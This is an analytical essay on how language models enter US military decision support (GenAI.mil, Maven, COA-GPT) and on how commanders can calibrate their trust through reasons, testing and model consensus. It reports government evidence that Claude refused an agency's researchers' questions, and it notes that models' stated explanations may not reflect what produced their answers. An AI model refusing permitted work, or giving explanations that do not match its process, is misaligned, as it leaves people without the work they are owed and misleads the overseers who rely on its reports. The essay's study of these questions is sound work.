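# Transparency of language models in military decision-making and the trust commanders can place in them

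## How language models enter military decisions and what calibrated trust means

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that generates text one piece at a time. Armed forces use these models in decision-support systems, software that gathers information or proposes actions but leaves the decision to a person. That person is often a commander, whose staff officers read incoming reports, track where forces are, and prepare courses of action, which are candidate plans for the commander to compare. Much of this staff work is reading and writing, which language models also do.

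Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controls concluded that people should trust a machine to the extent that it is reliable. This is hard for a commander to do with a language model, because its answers carry no sign of how they were produced. Three American systems show where this difficulty arises.

### Three systems in use or on trial

GenAI.mil is the US Defense Department's general portal to commercial language models. The department opened it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The military version of ChatGPT went live on 31 August 2026 for controlled unclassified information, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*. By September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and about half a million used it nearly every day, according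 to an official quoted by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Graham (2026) reported a conflicting count the same week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, so the totals are rough.

Most known military uses of language models are clerical. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* lists the tasks of summarising policy documents, drafting contracts, and helping with research and planning. The Pentagon intends to put the same kind of model on its secret and top-secret networks. A commander may already read a model's output without knowing it, as a paragraph in a staff paper.

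The Maven Smart System is much closer to the use of force. It grew out of a 2017 project for finding objects in drone footage, and Palantir has since turned it into a platform that combines more than 150 sources of data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, users see yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and the system recommends a weapon for each target. Image-recognition software draws the boxes. A language model, added later, lets people question the system in ordinary language, as Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains. The language model may do more than answer questions. Lyngaas reported in CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that tools such as Anthropic's model Claude sifted data during the 2026 war with Iran and flagged potential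 targets for commanders.

*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defense officials credit Maven with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of that war, and say it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. That averages roughly one target every three minutes, though staffs work in parallel and may have chosen many of the targets beforehand. Fewer people may also work on each target. Tom's Hardware relays a report that about 20 people in one Army corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war.

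In response to such concerns, Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). This explains who decides, but not what that person can see when deciding.

### One recommendation, from intent to approval

COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory, can be examined more closely because Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, published the model's instructions and their test results. It is still a testbed. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, an Army statement from July 2026, describes a trial at a large exercise in California and an interface on which leaders draw their intent on a shared map. The steps below follow the 2024 version, which took the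 intent as typed text.

Before the commander types anything, the developers have given the model a page of instructions. The instructions tell it to act as a commander's assistant and include a few sentences of doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence. They allow it to issue only two orders: move to a point and fight whatever is on the way, or engage a particular enemy unit. Every friendly unit must get an order, and neither order lets a unit wait in reserve. These limits shape every plan, but the map and summary that the commander reviews do not show them. The sample plan in the instructions also uses an order, "move_unit", that is not on the list, and nobody would find this error by looking at a map.

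The commander then states the mission. In the test scenario, it was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side. The model also receives a description of the terrain and a list of units. The commander can inspect all of this, since people or their sensors supplied it. But the list gives only a number, a type, a side and a position for each enemy unit. It has no field for who reported the position, how long ago, or how sure they were. The test took place in the computer game *StarCraft II*, where the positions are always correct. In the field, much of the uncertainty would be about these positions, and a list in this form would not pass it on to the model.

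The model generates its output in seconds, and the commander sees none of the process. The researchers could not look inside the model either, because they used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo over a network connection. Some designs also hide intermediate output. In a similar assistant tested in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), one model wrote a full plan that users never saw, and a second model turned it into suggested next steps.

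COA-GPT produces a plan with a name, a short overview and one order per unit, which the commander sees as arrows on a map beside a summary. The developers' template requires the overview to explain why the plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the alternatives, so a bad plan would come with the same assurances as a good one, even though the overview can read like a staff officer's reasoning. The template also puts the overview before the unit orders, and the model writes from beginning to end, so it writes that the plan is feasible before it writes the orders. The overview may well influence the orders, because later words depend on earlier ones, but it cannot be the result of checking them.

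The commander can now ask for changes. In the experiment, the feedback was the same each time. The first request was that both aviation units engage the enemy's aviation. The second was that only the scout unit take one of the bridges while the ground forces split into two groups and attack the enemy artillery. The redrawn maps showed both changes. At this step the commander can see whether the plan follows an instruction, but not why the earlier version was different.

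COA-GPT ran a plan through the game several times only after it was approved, then reported a score, friendly losses and enemy losses. The best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, and Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because each unit gets a single order at the start. The score alone would not show this, because it adds ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracts ten for each friendly unit lost. A commander approving the plan from the map and summary would not have had these numbers, although nothing in the design prevents running the simulation first.

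Having the figures earlier would bring a different risk. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, a study of COA-GPT, Italian Army major Gallitelli (2025) warns against relying too heavily on quantitative metrics. The warning has some merit here because the figures come from one scenario in which most of the enemy stayed in fixed positions.

### Why the answer comes without its causes

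If a conventional planning program rules out a bridge because a tank is too heavy, a programmer can point to the line of code that holds the load limit. A language model has no such line, because training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and nobody assigns a meaning to any one of them. To write the next piece of an answer, the computer converts everything so far (the instructions, the unit list, the words already written) into numbers and combines them with the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

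A plan to cross at a particular bridge is therefore the result of an enormous amount of arithmetic, which an enemy position, a phrase of doctrine and patterns from the training text may all have influenced. The answer does not show how much each contributed. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this, because it generates the explanation by the same process, as text that plausibly follows the question "why?", and that explanation may not match what produced the plan.

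The program also usually picks among likely pieces of text partly by chance. Goecks and Waytowich's game was mostly deterministic, and they attribute the spread in their results to differences between the plans the model wrote from the same mission. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents it could usefully summarise. The same conversation on another day produced different suggestions, for no reason they could find.

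### What can be opened to view, and for whom

"Transparency" can mean opening any of four quite different things.

One is the sources: the reports, images and database entries that went into an answer, with their provenance (the record of where each came from and what was done to it). On GenAI.mil, Gemini can tie its answers to stored search results, which a reader can check. Checking them helps less if the sources themselves are poor, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worried about those search results.

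The written reasoning is the text a model produces to set out steps or a justification, like COA-GPT's overview. It is the easiest thing to show a busy reader, but it is still unclear how well it matches the process behind the answer.

A test record shows how often a particular version of a system has been right, on which tasks and under what conditions. Reuters reported in *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* that Palantir had built parts of Maven around Claude. By October 2026, the Pentagon had replaced Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* that Palantir's technology chief said the change had no operational impact. Whether or not he is right, Claude's test record does not show how often the new model is right.

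Last, there is the inner computation, which consists of the weights and the numbers that pass through them. Studying it requires specialists and access to the model's files, which the makers of closed models do not share.

The people who might want to examine a system also differ in what they need. An intelligence analyst wants to know whether a cited report supports the claim, and may have time to read the report. A commander has to decide whether to act, perhaps within minutes and with many other decisions waiting. A tester examines hundreds of cases before the system reaches a headquarters, and cares more about patterns of failure than about any single answer. An investigator has to reconstruct afterwards what was on the screen, which version of the system produced it and who approved it.

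After an American strike hit an Iranian school, Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the US Joint Chiefs, told CNN's Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. It was still unclear whether AI had played any role. Access to a model's weights would be of little help to the commander in such a case, while an investigator would need more than a one-paragraph summary.

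### Calibrated trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, gives the standard account of trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow, though a commander who doubts a system may still rely on it for lack of time. Lee and See argue that trust matters most where fully understanding the machine is impractical, as is generally the case with a language model.

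Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. When trust exceeds capability, people accept advice they should have refused (over-reliance). Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Too little trust leads people to refuse good advice (under-reliance), as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes a related problem, automation bias, as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. The term also covers people who stop looking for such evidence.

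Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely trust tracks differences in a system's capability. Someone with poor resolution trusts a system about equally whether it is performing well or badly. That person's average level of trust may be sensible but useless for deciding whether to rely on the system in a particular case.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 85 are right, and a commander responds like this:

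| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Wrong | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The commander accepts 92% of the recommendations from a system that is right 85% of the time, so the commander's trust looks decently calibrated, if slightly too high. Acceptance is behaviour, though, and only a stand-in for trust. If we count a case as ending well when the commander accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one, 83 of the 100 cases end well (80 right recommendations accepted and 3 wrong ones rejected). Accepting everything unread would have given 85. The commander's scrutiny made the results slightly worse because five of the eight rejected recommendations were right.

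Bringing the acceptance rate down to exactly 85% would not fix this. A commander who accepted 85 of the 100 recommendations at random would average 74.5 good outcomes. Another who accepted 80 right ones and 5 wrong ones would get 90. Since both accept at the same rate, the difference in outcomes comes entirely from resolution.

The count weights both kinds of mistake equally, but in targeting they rarely do equal harm. Compared with accepting everything, the commander in the table gives up five right recommendations to avoid three wrong ones. That is worthwhile if acting on a wrong recommendation does more than five-thirds as much harm as rejecting a right one. A strike on the wrong building would normally far exceed that ratio, while a slow supply route might not reach it. The same pattern of acceptance could therefore be defensible in targeting but too cautious in supply planning.

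Information helps a commander with the decision at hand only if it tends to look different when the recommendation is wrong. COA-GPT's overview does this badly because its template requires a statement of feasibility every time. There are five main views on what would work better, or what commanders should base their trust on instead: reasons the commander can follow, tested performance, evidence people can use to check each output, a full record for later audit, and inspection of the model's inner workings by specialists. All five address what must be open to view, and to whom, for a commander's trust to match the model's reliability.

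## The view that a commander must be able to follow the reasons

On this view, a commander may act on a model's recommendation only after understanding why it is a good one. The case rests mainly on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which makes the people who order attacks responsible for a series of judgements. Supporters argue that commanders skip those judgements when they approve a strike because the system has usually been right, even if it is right again.

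### What the law asks a commander to judge

Military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires. Distinction limits attacks to fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out most of these rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties.

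Judgements of proportionality show the difficulty best. Suppose a language model summarises the file on an apartment block and describes it as a command post with low expected civilian harm. That estimate could rest on a recent count of residents, on one drone pass at midday when most people were out, or on reports that didn't mention residents. A commander would weigh the strike differently in each case. A commander who cannot find out the basis for the estimate cannot judge how much to rely on it, and in effect adopts a judgement that no person made. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes international humanitarian law, holds that the law's duties fall on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine.

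Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies the argument to whole systems, arguing that a force cannot comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it does not understand well enough, and that opacity makes these systems hard to test. This goes somewhat further than the treaty, which requires what is feasible and sets no level of understanding. Human Rights Watch also argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse. That argument is harder to answer, because a staff that set its own deadline could usually have set a later one, though a unit under fire may not have that choice.

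Officials often answer such worries by saying that a human always makes the decision. Two witnesses, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, challenged this on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives. They argued that an approval button does not show human control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists "the erosion of meaningful human control" among the concerns behind the hearing.

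The witnesses are right that a log entry reading "approved" looks the same whether an officer spent an hour on the file or two seconds. This matters more at the pace of recent operations. Lyngaas reported that retired general Michael Kurilla, who ran the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, said his command built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. If ten officers shared the approvals around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target. A single officer would have less than 90 seconds. The existence of an approval step doesn't show how carefully American officers actually review targets.

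### What the rules require people to understand

None of the main military rules quite requires a commander to understand the reasons for each recommendation, though one would expect them to if the legal argument is right.

| Rule | Who must understand | What they must understand | Level or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle (2020) | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, its development and its methods of operation, with auditable data sources and design documents | "Appropriate"; no test |
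| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Relevant personnel"; trained operators, for the controls | Technologies and data sources; what the system will do and its current status | "Appropriate" to the possible consequences; no test of explainability |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Relevant defence personnel; people who use a system or approve its use | Methods, data, design and documentation; capabilities and limits | "Sufficiently"; no test |
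| NATO's principle of explainability and traceability (2021) | Does not say | AI applications, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures | "Appropriately"; leaves validation to NATO or its members |
| UK principle of understanding, which JSP 936 puts into practice (2024) | Relevant individuals | AI systems and their outputs | "Appropriately"; no general threshold |
| Section 6602, US defence act for fiscal 2026 | Heads of intelligence agencies | The performance of their AI, including its transparency | Duty to track and evaluate; no level |
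| Section 6603 of the same act | Intelligence agencies that use publicly available models | Performance on similar criteria | Calls for standards and benchmarks, without setting them |

The American rules mostly concern the system as a whole. Engineers who know a model's design and data well could satisfy the "traceable" principle even if the commander knows neither. The British principle comes closest to the view in this section because it covers outputs as well as systems, but its "relevant individuals" need not include the commander.

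The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), asks for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), who annotated the text for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that this language was new and connected it with deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, which often produces systems that are hard to explain. Read literally, "explainable by" requires that relevant personnel be able to explain the technology, not that software explain each recommendation to a commander.

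Under the same directive, officials must write "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's AI principles, which evidently still lacked them three years after their adoption. The directive also makes a senior official responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it requires no equivalent threshold for transparency.

The directive's scope leaves a larger gap, because it expressly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. A language model that drafts a list of targets for a planning staff would probably fall outside the directive, unless lawyers treated the model as part of a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

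The Political Declaration is a set of voluntary commitments that the United States first presented in 2023 (*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, 2023). JSP 936 has more force within the UK government. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes it as the ministry's main policy on the responsible adoption of AI, and reports that each part of the ministry has nominated a senior officer to show that it has dealt with the ethical principles. This arrangement gives outsiders someone to ask, but does not specify how much understanding the officer should accept as enough.

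The two sections of the American defence act are statute, so they are harder to set aside than a department's own policy, but they govern intelligence agencies, not field commanders. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, called the framework threadbare and warned that criteria such as "efficacy" and "safety" could become a box-checking exercise unless someone turns them into concrete specifications. Section 6602 also provides for optional template contract terms that would reduce dependence on a supplier's proprietary information, which could help an agency examine what it has bought.

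### The January 2026 strategy and later changes

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January that left these rules in place but changed the priorities around them. The memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behavior matches what people want. It calls for new commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. Testers and staffs would then have at most a month to learn how a new model behaves before people start relying on it.

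Two other provisions could weaken the older rules directly. The strategy requires the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. It also sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are both department policy, so the board could presumably waive them. Congress had put one check on this in the defence act passed weeks earlier. As Toh explains, section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver of the directive, including the reason for it and its expected duration.

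The strategy's section on "responsible AI" does not mention understanding a model's output. It calls for models without ideological "tuning" and without supplier policies that limit lawful military use, and it requires "any lawful use" language in AI contracts within 180 days. Defense One (2026) listed responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove. The strategy mentions "interpretable results" once, as an aim of a project on deterrence.

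The 2023 directive was still in effect in May 2026, according to Lyngaas, who noted that it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" human judgement open to interpretation. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

Congress has meanwhile begun to address the gap in governance of decision-support tools. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said the proposal would require some kind of governance for the planning tools used in the Iran war. A Senate committee also adopted Senator Mark Kelly's measure on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, as Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*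 (2026) reported in June. Such wording may repeat the old problem of undefined terms. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, a critic of a different bill, by Senator Elissa Slotkin, said that requiring "appropriate" judgement without defining it creates a loophole.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September is more specific about code written by AI than the AI principles are about battle plans. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction treats such code as unverified input. People must review AI changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used.

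### Advisers and sensors that nobody can fully explain

Taken literally, the demand for reasons would rule out sources that commanders relied on long before language models existed. A captain who accepts a sonar operator's word that a faint sound is a submarine cannot reconstruct how the operator recognised it, and the operator may not be able to say. Few commanders could explain how a radar filters out birds. Staffs also give commanders computer models of combat that nobody has properly checked. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research which found that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

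The legal test is therefore whether a decision was reasonable given the information available. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for, among other things, laying waste to northern Norway as his troops retreated. He had feared a Soviet pursuit that for the most part did not come. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the danger could have seemed real to him at the time, even if he was mistaken. Gary Corn raised the same issue when he asked whether reliance was reasonable in the Iranian school strike. Lyngaas noted that the law places no explicit limit on where armed forces may use AI in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

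So a commander could lawfully rely on a system without following its reasons, if there were other good grounds for relying on it. But under the same standard, a commander who had time to ask where a claim came from and did not will have trouble showing that the reliance was reasonable. Corn, who now teaches law, has said that users of autonomous systems need confidence that the systems will stay within the law. That confidence could come from following a system's reasons or from testing it.

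Supporters of the view reply that a human adviser can be questioned and held to account. The captain can ask the sonar operator how sure they are and what else the sound might be. The operator has a reason to speak up when unsure, because a mistake could damage their career or, in a serious case, lead to a court martial. A model can also answer follow-up questions, often fluently, but it faces no penalty if the answer is wrong. Researchers also dispute whether a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its answer.

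The people who build, buy and use the model can still be held responsible for it if someone can establish that it played a part, but this is not always possible. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when the United States was pressed about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024, after reports of AI-enabled strikes there, the Pentagon answered that it could not determine whether it had used AI.

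The comparison with sensors also has a weakness. Engineers can explain a radar even if the commander cannot, and they know roughly when it fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) similarly observes that older automated weapons caused tragic accidents but followed a logic that investigators could read afterwards. A system that learned from data has no such logic, and its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is hard to predict.

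This reply has merit, but it does not show that a commander must know how a model works. Questioning an adviser gives the commander grounds for a conclusion, but it rarely reveals how the adviser's mind reached it, and people often misreport their own reasoning. In the apartment block example, the commander needs the count of residents and its date, but not an account of how the model found them. The legal argument therefore supports a demand for grounds much better than a demand for the mechanism.

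Supplying only the grounds for a recommendation is sometimes hard. If a model combines thousands of reports to rank 500 possible targets, there may be no short list of evidence that explains why one of them came third. A commander can check that the third target is a military objective, but the decision to strike it before those ranked below it still depends on the model's ranking.

### The case for barring some uses

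In the strict version of this view, armed forces should not use a model for decisions whose reasons people cannot follow. The International Committee of the Red Cross came close to this in 2021, when it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. As Hehir notes, the committee also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Both proposals concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so neither would stop a commander from taking a language model's advice.

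Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes further and calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI systems for use in the military kill chain. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes more narrowly that a system's explainability be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract.

The argument for a ban is that officers in a busy headquarters will not follow a warning to read the output carefully. If they have the tool on their screens and a queue of targets to work through, they will use it. Mistakes with lethal force also cannot be undone, which is a reason to require that a system be understood before it enters service.

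But the scope of the ban is hard to define. According to National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*, Lieutenant General Michael Conley told lawmakers that AI tools lowered the classification of intelligence during the Iran conflict so that drone operators could receive it faster. Amnesty's statement would appear to cover such tools, since they are used between a report and a possible strike, but a ban on recommendations without reasons would not, because they make no recommendations.

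A ban of this kind could also exclude the safer of two systems. Suppose one system gives clear reasons and misidentifies 6 targets in 100, while another gives no usable reasons and misidentifies 2. Under the strict version, a commander could use only the first. Supporters can make the serious objection that nobody knows whether the second system would remain as accurate in a new war. But that objection is about how well test results carry over, rather than the commander's right to reasons.

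Probasco and colleagues accept language models for decision support but would limit each one to a defined set of tested tasks. They are wary of the all-purpose "battle buddy" in some companies' demonstrations, which identifies enemy units, writes courses of action and sends commands to drones. They also want more scrutiny of any tool that predicts what people will do, because some uncertainty will remain however much data the tool has. Limiting models to defined, tested tasks would remove many of the uses that worry supporters of the strict version, without requiring anyone to follow the model's reasoning.

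Some officers are cautious for reasons consistent with either rule. National Herald reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said troops "have to be very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force, and that operators must remain confident that force will land only where they intend. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* describes the wider debate over how much human control is necessary as overwhelmingly about norms and much less about evidence. That description also fits the argument over bans.

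### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-known attempt to bar some military uses came from Anthropic, which had already provided Claude to the military when the Pentagon sought to employ it for "all lawful uses". The company objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited democratic values and the reliability of current AI, according to Plushcap's summary, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

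According to Amodei's account in Outlook Business' *Anthropic vs Pentagon*, the Pentagon threatened to cut off Anthropic's government contracts and label the company a supply chain risk. It carried out the second threat in a letter to Anthropic in early March. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company would challenge it in court. The designation lets the government keep Anthropic's products out of defence contracts.

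The Pentagon mainly argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its software will support. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He describes a broader restriction than the two uses MeriTalk lists, and the two sides seem to disagree about what the terms forbid.

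The Pentagon also argued that the model might fail its users. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government produced evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government feared that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment.

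Both sides complained partly about unpredictability. Anthropic doubted that current models were reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and the Pentagon doubted that Claude would do what an operator asked. Neither side asked that commanders be able to follow Claude's reasons. Anthropic's limits were much looser than the strict version of this view, since they allowed decision support.

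Courts have split over the designation, which rests on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California struck down one order as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the statute requires a reasonable finding of risk but not hostile intent by the supplier, while the dissenting judge would have required such intent.

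Seventeen former national security officials then asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion before doing the required review and that the ruling would discourage companies from building in safeguards. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

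## The view that tested performance should carry the trust

Some military writers and philosophers hold that a commander may act on a recommendation that nobody can explain, provided the system has been right often enough on similar tasks. Like both sides in the dispute over Claude, they focus on how a model behaves rather than on whether anyone can follow its reasoning.

### Plans that commanders may not understand

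Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, make the most direct military case for basing trust on tested performance. Hill holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Blair is an Army officer at Cyber Command. They begin with Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg. Grant defied the military orthodoxy of the time by marching his army deep into enemy territory and abandoning its supply lines. His subordinate William Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to put commanders in Sherman's position by proposing plans that look wrong but work.

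Hill and Blair think AI will find creative plans because it can search far more possibilities than people can and can learn by playing against itself. Their best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to Go masters but proved pivotal. Hill and Blair infer that the more creative a machine's plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand, since the machine optimises for winning and not for making sense to people.

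They think asking a model for an explanation would not help much. They compare such explanations to the story of Santa Claus, which gives a child a satisfying but false account of where the presents came from. A model can produce an explanation that is plausible, comforting and unrelated to how it reached its answer, and a commander in a hurry is unlikely to notice. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

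The examples do not adequately support the argument. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so AlphaGo could play a huge number of games and learn from each result. A language model that drafts courses of action has had far fewer wars to learn from. Most plans that look like blunders to experienced officers probably are blunders, and a commander needs some way to find the exceptions.

### The two gates

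Hill and Blair propose cross-checking, which field artillery already uses. Before a battery fires, crews calculate the firing data independently, and the mission proceeds only if the results match within a set tolerance. In the AI version, which Hill and Blair call calibration by consensus, several independently developed systems would work on the same problem, and a recommendation would gain trust only if the systems converged on it.

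Calibration by disagreement is modelled on how gunners adjust their fire. They expect the first rounds to miss, observe by how much, and correct their aim. When AI systems give conflicting answers, people treat the conflict as a sign to look for a hidden bias, bad data or odd behaviour before anyone acts. Both gates would run at machine speed, so people would spend their time on the conflicts. Hill and Blair argue that without the gates, supervisors can only approve the output without checking it or slow it to human speed.

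This would work best for tasks with one right answer, such as counting the vehicles in an image. It is much harder to apply to plans. Two correct firing solutions are nearly identical because the same physics determines both, but two good plans can send the main attack over different bridges. Someone would have to define how much two plans may differ and still count as agreeing, which Hill and Blair do not do. Both artillery calculations also start from the same target location. If an observer reports the wrong building, the calculations will agree and the shells will hit the wrong building. AI systems that read the same intelligence reports share this weakness.

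The gates might also have stopped Grant's plan. Grant and Sherman were competent judges who disagreed about it, so a consensus gate would have held it back for a person to examine. That person would have had to decide whether the plan was brilliant or reckless, which is the judgement Hill and Blair doubt people can make. Hill and Blair point out that Sherman went along because he knew and trusted Grant. That trust came from his experience of Grant rather than from a second opinion.

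### What agreement between models is worth

Suppose three models are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Suppose instead that the second model errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, and the third errs in 80% of the cases where both others do. All three are then wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 4.8%, of cases, which is 48 times as often. The 60% and 80% are illustrative. The table completes the example by assuming that errors overlap to the same degree for every pair of models.

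| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 72.9% | 83.2% |
| Models split, so a person looks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 4.8% |

If all three models give the same wrong answer whenever they are all wrong, a consensus gate lets those answers through. About 1 in 730 of the answers that pass would then be wrong if the models' errors were independent, and about 1 in 18 if they overlapped. The gate is still worth having, since 1 in 18 is little more than half the error rate of a single model. But overlapping errors also make the models disagree less often, so a staff could take the lack of disagreement as a good sign when the models are making the same mistakes.

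In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, with 71 models answering 14,042 questions on Helm and 349 models answering 12,032 questions on one run by the company HuggingFace. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

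The 60% on Helm is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, while the 60% in the example is how often one model is wrong when another is. Both rates matter, because a consensus gate fails only when the models are wrong together and in the same way. Multiple-choice questions also leave few ways to be wrong, so wrong free-form plans might match less often.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them on different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Buying from several suppliers therefore does not guarantee that their models' errors will be independent. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family shared no fewer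 errors with the model it was meant to complement.

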